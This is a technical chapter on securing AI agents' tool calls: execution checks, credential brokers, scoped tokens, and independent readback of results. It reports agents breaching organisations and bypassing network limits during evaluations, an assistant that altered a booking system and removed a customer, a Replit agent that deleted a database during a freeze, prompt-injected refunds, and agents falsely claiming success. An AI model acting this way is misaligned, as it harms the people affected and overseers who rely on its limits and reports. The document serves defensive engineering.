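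Even a complete entry for order 4817 would be weak evidence that the customer has her money. Wu and colleagues state that successfully using a permission does not establish that the outside action completed correctly.

### What the proposals trust and what they have tested

| Proposal | What it trusts | What it specifies | Status and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AARM (February 2026) | The checking system, its keys and policies, and the operating system, network and hardware | What a product must intercept, decide and record | A specification, with procedures for testing products |
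| Parallax (April 2026) | The engine process and the way its operator installs it | Separate agent and engine processes, with several layers of checks | Working software; 280 attacks and 50 legitimate calls |
| Das's draft (August 2026) | The services that issue permissions and make the calls | Pseudocode and data formats for dispatch | An individual proposal that expires in February 2027 |
| Execution-grant profile by Wu and colleagues (September 2026) | The supplied evidence and clock, the policy store, and the software that makes the call | When a permission may be issued and used | A small Python program; decision, lifecycle and concurrency tests |

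Das's draft uses the capitalised "MUST" and "MUST NOT" of internet standards, but its intended status is "informational", so even publication would not make it a standard, and vendors are not obliged to follow it. Several of its main terms come from Das's separate draft on AI in communication networks. The pseudocode is a useful checklist for anyone writing a host.

Wu and colleagues tested how their program handles simultaneous operations on a permission, the part of their specification that is easiest to get wrong. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use one permission at the same time, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, revocation and use of a permission raced each other, and every race ended in a valid state. The program also gave the specified result in 34 test decisions and 15 lifecycle checks. Building a separate verifier was worthwhile because it showed that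 the two programs classified a transfer with an empty target differently.

The whole test ran in the memory of one program, with a single lock controlling access to the permission and a simulated payment as the effect. A correctly written lock should produce those results. They show that the program follows the specification, but provide little evidence about how a payment service spread over several servers would behave. The researchers do not claim that the program is ready for production, and they assume that every route to the effect goes through the host.

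Fokou tested Parallax by assuming the agent was already compromised and sending harmful calls directly to the engine's checker. In earlier runs with live models, three models had refused every attack on their own, so Fokou could not tell whether the checker helped. Under the default settings, the checker blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate calls. Under the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate calls.

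These figures are good evidence that the checker works on the attacks Fokou wrote, and weaker evidence that it works on new ones. After the first version of the policy missed several kinds of attack, Fokou added rules for sensitive files and 17 patterns for dangerous shell commands, and reported the results of the improved version. The checker wrongly denied none of 50 calls, but at 95% confidence the true rate of wrong denials could still be almost 6%. Explicit rules accounted for only 43 of the blocked attacks. Pattern matching and a trained classifier stopped 163, and the rest went to the language model or, in one case, a simulated human reviewer.

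The tests also don't cover Parallax's central claim, that a compromised agent process can't get around the engine. Fokou's test program skipped the agent process, so the tests included no attempt to break out of it. The 98.9% block rate measures the quality of the rules and classifiers. Testing the separation between the agent process and the engine would require attacking it directly.

### Configuration belongs to the trusted base

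All of these designs depend on someone setting up the boundary correctly. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their own had failed during tests or training. Anthropic reported in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation the same month.

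Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot despite network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause in other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

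Agents in a hacking test have been told to attack things, so these cases are weak evidence of how often a support agent would look for a way around its host. They are better evidence of how the people who run hosts can make mistakes, since two companies with a lot of expertise and every reason to be careful still ended up with agents acting on systems outside the intended boundary. The trusted base, meaning everything that has to work for a security guarantee to hold, includes the host's code and the network settings, test environments and accounts around it. One wrong setting can open a second route to the payment system, and money can then leave by that route even while the refund policy keeps returning correct verdicts.

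Parallax tests its boundary each time it starts. Before any user interaction, the agent process tries several actions that should be blocked, such as reading a file on the host machine and connecting to a forbidden address. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start. These tests can catch a mistake that looks fine in a configuration file, but they cover only the routes that somebody thought to test, and a later change to a setting goes undetected until the next start. An operator can shorten that delay by repeating the tests on a schedule and after every change to the network or the tools.

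## Tool brokers that hold the credentials and limit their scope

In the earlier shell example, the agent could bypass the refund policy because its process could read the company's payment key. A tool broker keeps that key away from the agent and gives each call only the access it needs. Even if the agent has another route to the payment system, it can do much less harm without the key.

### What an account-wide key exposes

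An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify the account it is using. *Back to the Future*, an article from NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledges that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the quickest way to get a prototype working. Such a key usually gives access to the whole service. It also doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone with a copy can make the same calls. Copies tend to end up in configuration files and logs.

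When an agent holds the key to a payment system, its mistakes can do anything the key permits, and its requests look valid to the payment system. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), by six agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all that access and starts approving payments, which the logs record as the trusted agent's normal activity.

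In August 2025, attackers stole over-broad credentials from Drift, an AI chat agent that Salesloft sold for use on business websites. The credentials were tokens for Drift customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records, and the attackers spent about ten days exporting records with them. Google's threat intelligence group described the campaign in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) and put the number of potentially affected organisations at more than 700. The attackers didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's software because their requests carried valid tokens. They also searched the exported text for more passwords and keys. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the support messages it had lost.

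A chat agent may need to look up one visitor or open one support case, but it probably doesn't need to export every case a company has ever received. The model did nothing wrong here, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents misuse their access, but it is much better evidence of the damage an attacker can do with a broad token.

### A brokered refund

Once the host is ready to send the correct $40 refund, the call goes through six steps:

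1. **Name the operation.** The host sends the broker the approved call: a refund on order 4817 of 4,000 cents to `card_8841`. The request contains no payment key, because neither the model nor the host has one.
2. **Identify the agent.** The broker checks a signature or certificate that belongs to this agent alone. The joint guidance recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a registry of known agents, and refusing any agent or key that isn't in it.
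3. **Identify the user and the task.** The broker looks up in the host's records which employee started the session and which order the task concerns.
4. **Obtain a narrow credential.** The broker requests a token for this one refund, or derives one from a stronger credential that it holds.
5. **Call the service.** The broker attaches the credential and sends the request to the payment system.
6. **Filter the result.** The reply may contain card details, or an error message that repeats the request with its credential. The broker returns only the fields on a fixed list, such as the refund number, amount and status.

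The model never receives the key, so planted text can't make it reveal the key. Planted text can still make the model send the broker requests that misuse the key, so preventing misuse depends on the policy and the key's scope.

The software that uses a credential can also run separately from the broker that grants access to that credential. Project Navi, a company that responded to a NIST request for comments, proposes three containers for coding agents: an untrusted one for the agent, a hardened one for the broker, and a privileged one that runs approved operations. A flaw in the software that runs the operations would not then automatically expose the broker.

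### Making the call or handing out a token

In the refund example, the broker makes the call itself. A broker can instead issue a short-lived token that lets another program call the service directly.

| | Broker makes the call | Broker hands out a token |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds a usable credential | Only the broker | The program that makes the call, until the token expires |
| What limits the arguments | Any rule the broker can apply | Only limits the token can express and the service enforces |
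| Stopping access | Immediate | May have to wait for expiry |
| Filtering results | The broker can do it | Another component has to do it |
| Load | All traffic passes through the broker | The broker works only when it issues a token |

For payments, the extra control is worth the extra traffic. A token that can read one storage folder for ten minutes is better for a coding agent that has to download 50 gigabytes from that folder. The tool's own process should hold the token so that the token never enters the model's context.

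A token also stores an authorisation decision that can go out of date. In another of the joint guidance's hypothetical cases, a support agent keeps relying on cached authorisations after an attacker has compromised its scheduling component. The attacker gets into sensitive account functions and from there reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance recommends checking identity and authorisation on every request. A company loses that check for a token's lifetime if a service accepts the token until it expires without consulting another system.

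### The largest loss under each scope

A scope can limit the operation, the object, the amount, the recipient, the lifetime of the credential and the number of uses. These limits do different amounts of work, which a calculation of the largest possible loss makes visible. Let B be the money the credential can reach, a the largest amount per refund, u the number of permitted uses, r the number of refunds an attacker can send per second, and t the seconds until expiry. The largest loss is

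`L = min(B, a × n), where n = min(u, r × t)`

The payment system pays whatever the credential allows, as it did with the injected $400. Suppose the payment account contains $250,000 and an attacker can send ten refunds per second. With no limit on the amount, a single refund can take everything, so L equals B.

| Scope of the token | Calculation | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole account, no expiry | One refund takes the balance | $250,000, plus later deposits |
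| Whole account, five minutes | One refund takes the balance | $250,000 |
| At most $40 per refund, any order, five minutes | 10 × 300 × $40 | $120,000 |
| At most $40 per refund, order 4817, five minutes | 10 × 300 × $40 | $120,000 |
| At most $40, order 4817, five minutes, one use | 1 × $40 | $40 |

Expiry alone barely helps, because five minutes is enough time to empty an account. Limiting the token to order 4817 doesn't reduce the possible loss either, because this payment system doesn't compare refunds with what the customer paid. If it did, the most that could be lost with the fourth token would be $40. The limit on uses reduces the possible loss from $120,000 to $40, but only if the payment system or the broker records the first use and refuses the second.

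The last $40 could still go to a stranger. If the scope also limits refunds to the original card, the worst outcome is a refund the customer wasn't owed.

These figures apply to one token. If a manipulated agent asks for refunds on 500 different orders and the broker issues a $40 token for each, the company can lose $20,000 without any token exceeding its scope. The broker therefore also needs a total limit, such as $2,000 per day for this agent. The calculation also counts only money lost through the payment system. It gives a token that can only read customer records a largest loss of zero, although the Drift attackers did their damage by reading data.

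### Narrowing a credential with macaroons

Hardy's capability combined a reference to a file with permission to write to it. Many capability systems also allow attenuation, which means that the holder of a capability can make a weaker version to pass on but can't make a stronger one. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2014) showed how to do this for web services with a chain of codes. HMAC is a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code, which nobody can compute without the key. Starting from a secret K that only the verifying service knows, a refund credential might develop like this:

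```
sig0 = HMAC(K,    "support-refunds")
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "order = 4817")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "amount_cents <= 4000")
sig3 = HMAC(sig2, "time < 14:05")
```

The recipient gets the identifier, the three conditions and `sig3`. To add a condition, such as `destination = card_8841`, the recipient uses `sig3` as the key for the next code. To remove the time limit, the recipient would need `sig2`, which nobody can compute from `sig3`. The service recomputes the chain from K, then tests each condition against the request.

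The holder of a macaroon can narrow it without contacting the issuer, so an agent that delegates part of its work can reduce the access it passes on. A condition can also require proof from another service, for example that a manager has approved the refund. But anyone who steals a macaroon can use it within its conditions.

The service also has to support macaroons. If the payment company accepts only ordinary API keys, the broker can verify the macaroon itself and then make the call with the key it holds.

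### What OAuth can express

OAuth is the usual standard for giving an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. An authorisation server issues a token whose scope is traditionally a list of short labels such as `refunds:write`. These labels don't specify an order number or an amount. Three extensions to OAuth are relevant to the refund.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, 2020) lets a program trade one token for another. The broker could present a token for the employee and one for the agent, and ask for a new token that only the payment system will accept. The new token can identify both the employee and the agent acting for them, so the payment system can log both. The standard also supports impersonation, where the agent is indistinguishable from the employee. The authorisation server's rules determine whether the new token gives narrower access than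 the original ones.

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396, 2023) replaces the short label with structured data:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "order": 4817,
  "max_amount": {"currency": "USD", "value": "40.00"},
  "destination": "card_8841"
}]
```

The standard defines the container and a few common fields. The `refund` type is invented for this example. A payment company would have to define such a type and enforce every field in it, because `max_amount` has no effect if the company ignores it.

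The third extension, DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), protects against stolen tokens. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. DPoP binds a token to a private key that stays with the program using it. The program signs a small proof for each request, and someone who has copied only the token can't produce one. NIST expects this to mitigate many cases of token theft. The proof covers the web address and method of a request but not its body, which contains the amount, so the token still needs its own limit. DPoP also doesn't protect against a hijacked process that can use the private key.

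The Model Context Protocol (MCP) builds on these standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes OAuth as the protocol's main method of authorising agents' access. An MCP server sits between the agent and a service such as the payment system. The November 2025 revision of the MCP specification forbids the server from forwarding the token it received from the agent's side to that service. The server must check that the token it received was issued for it, and it needs a separate token from the service's authorisation server to call the service.

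Without this rule, one token would have to work at several services, and a compromised server could use it at all of them. The payment system would also be less able to identify which program was calling.

The rule has limited reach because authorisation is optional in MCP, and under the specification, servers that run as local programs should take their credentials from their environment. A local refund server can therefore hold an account-wide payment key in an environment variable and still comply. MCP also lets a server ask the user for more information during a task, so a malicious server could ask for a password. NIST notes a warning in the protocol against using this feature for sensitive information.

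### The user's rights and the agent's rights

A broker has to decide whose authority a call uses. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act on behalf of a user, whose permissions must then bound the agent's actions, from agents that a schedule or an event sets off with no user involved. When there is a user, the safe rule is an intersection:

`allowed calls = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task`

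For an employee who asks the support agent to handle order 4817, the rule might work like this:

| Proposed call | Employee's rights | Agent's rights | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 on order 4817 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Refund $60 on order 4818 | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |
| Change the employee's own bank details | Yes | No | No | Deny |
| Read the fraud note on order 4817 | No | Yes | Yes | Deny |

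An agent that borrows the employee's login gets only the permissions in the first column and could change the bank details. An agent that uses only its own account could show the fraud note to an employee who isn't allowed to see it, which makes it a confused deputy. The joint guidance gives a hypothetical example of the second mistake. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Checking the requester's rights would have stopped the deletion. If the request had come from an administrator who may delete logs, only a limit tied to the task would have helped.

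Limiting an agent to the rights it shares with its user needs adjusting when the agent deals directly with customers. Customers have no right to issue refunds, so an agent limited this way couldn't issue them either. The company has to give the agent its own right to issue refunds, and use the customer's identity to determine which orders the agent may act on.

Sharing a login also destroys the record of who did what. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials, and argues that each agent should instead have its own identity, linked to the person or system operating it. The joint guidance also recommends this, along with credentials that expire when the job is complete and fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. Under the guidance, agents may not change their own privileges, and any delegation needs an expiry time and a record of who granted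 what to whom. The guidance doesn't measure how much these practices help, and its scenarios are invented. It also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a limit that many companies with a refund agent already exceed.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In its concept paper, NIST asks how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how to handle authority that an agent exercises for someone else. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The principles come from *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October. As Biometric Update summarises them, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and what the agent may do should be kept separate from what it decides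 to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet meet every tenet, and it has yet to produce the practice guide with worked implementations.

### Where narrow credentials stop helping

Many services don't offer credentials as narrow as the $40 token. If the payment company offers only an account-wide key, the broker has to hold that key and apply the limits in its own software. The agent still can't spend more than $40, but anyone who breaks into the broker can spend $250,000. A company can reduce that figure by limiting what the key can access, for example by paying refunds from a separate account that contains only $2,000 and topping it up each morning. B is then $2,000, even if someone breaks into the broker.

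An agent can also cause harm while staying within a correct scope. A $40 refund to the original card may go to a customer who kept the goods, and no token can detect that. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian incident in which an AI assistant, asked to reserve gym classes, changed a booking system so that it could book beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The Australian authorities treated the incident as a case of misaligned goals. A credential limited to the user's own bookings should have protected the other customer if the booking system enforced the limit, but it wouldn't have prevented an unwanted booking in the user's own name.

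An agent with a narrow credential may find a broader one. NIST warns that agents can gain more access by exploiting vulnerabilities or using forgotten credentials they find. Whoever installs a broker must therefore also find and cancel the old payment keys in configuration files, or the shell command from the earlier example will still work.

Delegation between agents adds another difficulty. If the support agent passes the refund to a payments agent, the second agent's access should be no wider than the first agent's access for this task:

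`scope of the second agent ⊆ scope of the first agent`

The structure of macaroons enforces this, as long as the second agent has no other credential. With OAuth token exchange, enforcement depends on the server's rules. A token can list the earlier agents in the chain, but RFC 8693 requires services to treat that list as information only and to base access decisions on the current actor. A payment system that follows the standard would therefore not treat an untrusted agent at the start of the chain as a reason to refuse a refund. Transaction Tokens, a newer proposal that NIST mentions, are designed to carry the original authorisation through a chain of calls so that access narrows along the way.

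Narrow scopes can also combine to permit an action that none of them permits alone. If one agent may read the fraud note and another may email customers, the first can pass the note to the second, which can then email it to a customer, and neither exceeds its own scope. Preventing that leak requires labels that stay with the data as it moves between agents.

Finally, a broker puts many credentials in one place. Dehghantanha's survey lists brokers and credential issuers among the components that, if compromised, undermine the security of the whole system. In the Drift theft, attackers who broke into one vendor obtained tokens for hundreds of customers. Splitting the broker by service or customer reduces what an attacker can steal in one break-in. So does keeping the master keys in separate hardware that signs requests without releasing the keys, although an intruder can still use the hardware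 to sign requests until someone notices.

How much a company has to shut down after a break-in also depends on how finely it has divided its credentials. To stop the thefts, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, which disconnected every customer, including those whose tokens the attackers had not used. If each agent has its own identity and credential, a company can cut off one support agent and keep the others working.

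## Reading the result back independently

The policy allowed the $40 refund, the host sent the request unchanged, and the credential permitted nothing else. The payment system returned "success" to the broker, but the customer may still not have her money.

People often treat four separate claims about an action as one:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The policy allowed the refund | The verdict in the host's log | The host crashes before it sends the call |
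| The host sent the refund | The dispatch entry in the log | The network loses the request, or the payment system rejects it |
| The tool reported success | The reply to the request | The reply means only that the request is in a queue, or the tool has a bug |
| The intended refund exists | The payment system's own records | The refund was a bad decision in the first place |

A tool can also report an error when the action succeeded. For example, the payment system might pay a refund, but the connection drops before its reply reaches the tool.

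*Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026), a conceptual paper on engineering agents, describes the mistake of assuming that "execution equals success". In July 2025, a user of Google's Gemini command-line tool lost data (ITPro, *The Replit vibe coding incident*). According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the tool had never checked whether its command to create a folder had worked.

None of the earlier controls establishes the fourth claim, because they can block a call but can't ensure that the payment goes through. Someone has to check the payment system afterwards.

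### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers already knew the reason in 1984, when Saltzer, Reed and Clark asked in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* where a system should put its reliability checks. Their main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. One program reads the file from A's disk, the network carries it in packets, and a second program writes it to B's disk. A disk fault, a bug in the copying code, a memory error, a lost packet or a crash can damage the copy.

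Making one step more reliable doesn't fix the others, since even a perfect network can't prevent disk faults. The paper's alternative to improving each step is to store a checksum, a short value computed from the file's contents, with the file. After the transfer, B reads the file back from its own disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A. The transfer counts as complete only if the two values match. This comparison covers every step, including steps with faults nobody predicted.

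Saltzer and colleagues describe a case at M.I.T. where no one made such a comparison. The network checked each packet on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed it was reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and one gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

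Delivery receipts have a similar weakness. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered, but this was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the program at the far end could report that. Similarly, if a refund tool replies "success" when the payment company accepts a request, the reply doesn't confirm that the refund was made.

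In the paper, checks at the lower levels are worthwhile only because they make retries rarer. That part of the argument doesn't apply to agents, because a file can easily be copied again but a $400 payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover. The policy, the host and the broker therefore have to stop such a payment beforehand. But they still can't confirm the result, just as the lower-level checks in the paper can't.

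The designer also has to decide where the "end" is. If the company promises to issue a refund, the end is the payment company's records. If it promises that the money will reach the customer's card, the end is her bank, which the company usually can't query, so the closest available evidence is a record that the refund has settled.

In aviation, a pilot gives a readback by repeating a controller's instruction, such as a new altitude, so the controller can check that the pilot heard it correctly. This happens before the aircraft changes altitude. An agent that answers "I will refund $40 to the original card" gives the same kind of readback, which can expose a misunderstanding but can't show whether the refund was made. Independent readback happens after the action, like checking the aircraft's altitude a few minutes later.

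### From postcondition to verdict

For the refund, the check has six steps:

1. Before the call goes out, software writes the postcondition from the approved call and the order record. Someone who writes the check afterwards may fit it to whatever they find.
2. A separate program, the reader, records the prior state by listing the refunds that already exist on order 4817. There are none.
3. The host sends the refund.
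4. The reader queries the payment company's records with a credential that can view refunds but can't create them.
5. The reader compares every required field with the postcondition.
6. The reader returns true, false or unknown, along with the values it found.

Let R₀ be the set of refunds on the order before the call and R₁ the set afterwards. The postcondition is that exactly one new refund r exists, with the right contents:

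```
R₁ \ R₀ = {r}
r.amount_cents = 4000
r.currency     = "USD"
r.destination  = card_8841
r.status       = settled
```

The prior state matters when an older record looks like the expected one. Suppose the order had cost $80 and an employee had refunded $40 last week. If the agent's $40 refund now fails, a check for "a $40 refund on order 4817" finds the old one and returns true. An employee could also issue a refund by hand between the two readings. If the payment company stores an identifier that the host sent with its request, the reader can tell the agent's refund from the employee's.

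The reader could find any of these:

| Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One new refund: $40, original card, settled | True |
| One new refund: $400, original card, settled | False: wrong amount |
| One new refund: $40, another account, settled | False: wrong destination |
| Two new refunds of $40 | False: one too many |
| One new refund: $40, original card, pending | Unknown: it may still fail |
| One new refund: $40, settled, no destination shown | Unknown: a required field is missing |
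| No new refund five seconds after the call | Unknown: the record may not be visible yet |
| No answer from the payment company | Unknown |

A check only for whether a refund exists would accept the $400 refund in the second row. The verdict is false if any required field is definitely wrong, true if all of them are right, and unknown otherwise. The verdict on a pending $400 refund is therefore false, because the amount is already wrong.

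The payment company has accepted a pending refund but not yet paid it, and the refund can still fail, for example if the customer has closed the card. A company that doesn't want to wait can write a weaker postcondition that accepts either "pending" or "settled". The reader then returns true much earlier, but the agent may tell the customer only that the company has issued the refund, not that the money has arrived.

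### Why "unknown" must stay unknown

Large systems often keep several copies of their data. A change goes to one copy first and reaches the others later, so a query to a copy that hasn't been updated yet will miss a refund that exists. Finding the correct record is good evidence that the refund exists, but finding nothing a few seconds after the call is weak evidence that it doesn't. After a deletion, an outdated copy still shows the deleted record, so finding the record soon after the call is weak evidence that the deletion failed.

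The reader should repeat the query at growing intervals until a deadline based on how long the service usually takes to update. Some services' answers include how recent the data is. If the data is more recent than the call and shows no refund, and the request can't still be waiting in a queue, the reader can return false. Without that information, the verdict stays unknown at the deadline and a person has to investigate.

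Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives a precise account of why a better model can't resolve this uncertainty by itself. Let h and h′ be two possible histories, Γ what the agent can observe, and A(h) the set of next actions that are safe after h. The agent faces what Wang calls operational ambiguity when

`Γ(h) = Γ(h′)  and  A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅`

Suppose the refund request times out. In h the payment system paid the refund, so the agent should stop. In h′ the request never arrived, so the company still owes the customer $40. Both histories look like the same timeout, and no action is right in both. A model can guess which is more likely, but it can't guarantee the right choice. A readback helps by making the two histories look different. (The other remedy in Wang's paper is to make repeating the request harmless, which is the purpose of an idempotency key.)

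A program that stores the outcome of a refund only as yes or no has to record every timeout as one or the other. If it records yes, the agent tells the customer that her refund is complete and closes the case, and nobody checks again until she complains. If it records no, somebody may pay her twice. The program needs a third value, "unknown", and the host should keep the $40 reserved while the refund has that value.

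### What makes a readback independent

A readback can repeat the error it is supposed to catch if it shares a faulty part with the original action. It can share four things:

| Shared part | How a wrong refund gets through | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | The host and the reader both use a key for the payment company's test system, where the refund does exist | A separate read-only key for the live account |
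| Code path | One library turns 4,000 cents into 40 before sending and multiplies by 100 when reading, but the payment company counts in cents, so the customer gets 40 cents | Different code that compares the stored values directly |
| Data source | The reader checks the company's order record, which the refund tool updated itself | The payment company's own records |
| Author of the check | The agent misreads the request and writes a check that matches its misreading | Software that builds the check from the approved call and the order record |

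Separating the readback from the action doesn't help when the record itself is wrong. Only the payment company keeps the record of its refunds, so every query would return the same error. A bank statement provides a second source, but a slower one. Saltzer and colleagues note that banks already audit at this level, and that an audit can reveal a withdrawal from the wrong account as well as errors in the underlying software.

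Invented numbers show how much a shared part can cost. Suppose a company's agents make N calls and a share f of them report success falsely. A share s of those false successes also defeats the readback because of something shared, and the readback misses a share m of the rest. The number that nobody detects is

`N × f × (s + (1 − s) × m)`

With 10,000 calls and f = 2%, there are 200 false successes. If nothing is shared and m = 5%, the readback misses 10 of them. If a fifth of the false successes also defeat the readback, those 40 get through, and the readback misses 5% of the remaining 160, which is 8 more, for a total of 48.

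Making the reader more accurate barely reduces that total. Lowering the miss rate from 5% to 1% leaves about 42 undetected errors, whereas halving the shared failures leaves 29. In this example, a company should separate the two paths before it improves the reader's accuracy.

### Agents checking their own work

An agent's check of its own work is the least independent kind. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well such checks work for ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. For each run, they found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, replayed the run up to that point in a fresh environment, and scored the solution with the benchmark's official tests. They could then compare the result of the agent's own check with the test result.

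These are averages over the ten models:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent went on to check | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.4% |
| Reported errors that were real | 92.7% |
| Solutions that passed the agent's check and were correct | 51.5% |
| Detected errors that the agent went on to repair | 49.4% |

When an agent finds a fault in its own work, it is usually right. When it finds none, the solution is about as likely to be wrong as right. Part of the reason is that most of the solutions were wrong to begin with. Let c be the share of solutions that are correct before the check, p the share of correct solutions that pass, and d the share of wrong solutions that the check detects. Ignoring the few checks that gave no usable result, the chance that a passed solution is correct is

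`c × p / (c × p + (1 − c) × (1 − d))`

With the study's averages of c = 31.9%, p = 90.3% and d = 61.4%, a pass is right about 52% of the time. On the 10,000 hypothetical calls, of which 98% are correct, a pass from the same check would be right 99% of the time, but the check would still miss about 77 of the 200 false successes. A company evaluating a readback should therefore feed it known errors and count how many it misses, because when most actions succeed, the share of correct passes can be high even if the check misses many errors.

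The same effect appears between models. GPT-5.5 detected 49.6% of its wrong solutions, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B detected 69.8%. Solutions that GPT-5.5 passed were still more likely to be correct (64.2% against 29.8%), because about half of its first solutions were correct, compared with 12% for the smaller model. The stronger model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot.

Luo and colleagues used language models to find the first complete solution and classify each check. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three judge models were right on all the labels together in 77% to 87% of cases. Luo and colleagues also counted only the first round of checking, though agents often continued. Average accuracy rose from 31.9% to 57.3% between the first complete solution and the end of the run. Agents should keep checking their work, but a company shouldn't accept the results of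 those checks as proof.

### A check that never sees the agent's account

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce system for operating desktop software. A separate checker, called the finish gate, runs whenever the main agent declares a task complete. The gate, also a language model, receives the user's original instruction and access to the computer, but not the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. It must find the file or application data that the task was meant to change, and it may not accept evidence found only in a side file that the agent created. If it rejects the result, the agent gets another attempt, up to three rounds.

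In one example, an agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A complete copy was in the Downloads folder, but the gate checked the calendar's own storage and found only 8 events.

Yang and colleagues tested the system with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks. With the gate, the agent fully completed 26.9% of them, compared with 23.1% without it, a difference of only four tasks. These were the gate's final verdicts on the 105 tasks that reached it:

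| Final verdict | Fully correct results | Flawed results |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Reject | 1 | 8 |

The gate passed 68 of 76 flawed results. The table somewhat understates the gate's usefulness, because it leaves out faults that the agent fixed after an earlier rejection. The agent had to retry 28 tasks, and 6 of those ended up fully correct. Even so, only 28 of the 96 results that passed were fully correct.

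Yang and colleagues found that a structural check, such as whether the right file exists and contains the changes, could have caught only 14 of the misses. Most of the others involved a wrong value or a misread instruction. The gate had to work out the right values from the same documents as the agent, and it often made the same mistake, which Yang and colleagues call a common-mode failure. Hiding the agent's account removes one cause of shared failure, but s in the earlier formula stays high because two readers can misinterpret a document in the same way without communicating.

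The gate sometimes catches a wrong value. On a task with 40 sales leads, it recomputed every lead's status and rejected one status that came from an outdated record. The agent then found a newer email and corrected the entry.

A refund is easier to check than these tasks because the approved call already specifies $40 and `card_8841`, so the reader doesn't have to determine how much the customer should get. But if the policy approved the wrong amount, the reader will find that amount in the payment company's records and still return true.

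### The same task with and without a readback

Wang's experiment measures what a readback adds when the agent can query the actual state. It compares pairs of runs with the same task, starting data, fault and model. In only one run of each pair can the agent check whether the required state holds. The test software makes the tool report success when the required state doesn't hold, or failure when it already does. Scoring uses the stored data, not the agent's final message.

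Over 144 pairs, verification reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 18.1 to 37.5. The average conceals large differences between the three models:

| Model | Reduction in incorrect claims (points) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol received the verification results and could use them, but it gained nothing from them because it already reported outcomes cautiously and avoided the false claims that the test was designed to provoke. Readback is still useful with an agent this cautious. If the agent says it can't confirm a refund, it has made no false claim, but the company still has to find out whether the customer was paid.

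In a smaller test, the tool reported that an action was complete when it had taken only partial effect. Verification reduced incorrect claims by 51.9 points, but the test had only 27 pairs, so the interval is wide (25.9 to 77.8). A partly completed action is easy to mistake for a finished one, as the calendar with 8 of its 14 events shows.

Wang injected all of these faults deliberately, mostly in simulated services. The results are good evidence that a readback corrects false reports when they occur, but they don't show how often real tools report falsely. A company can estimate that rate for its own agents by reading back a sample of past actions and counting the mismatches.

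### When the agent wrongly reports a failure

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, Fortune). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It belonged to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the tool and describing his experience online. Replit's chief executive publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

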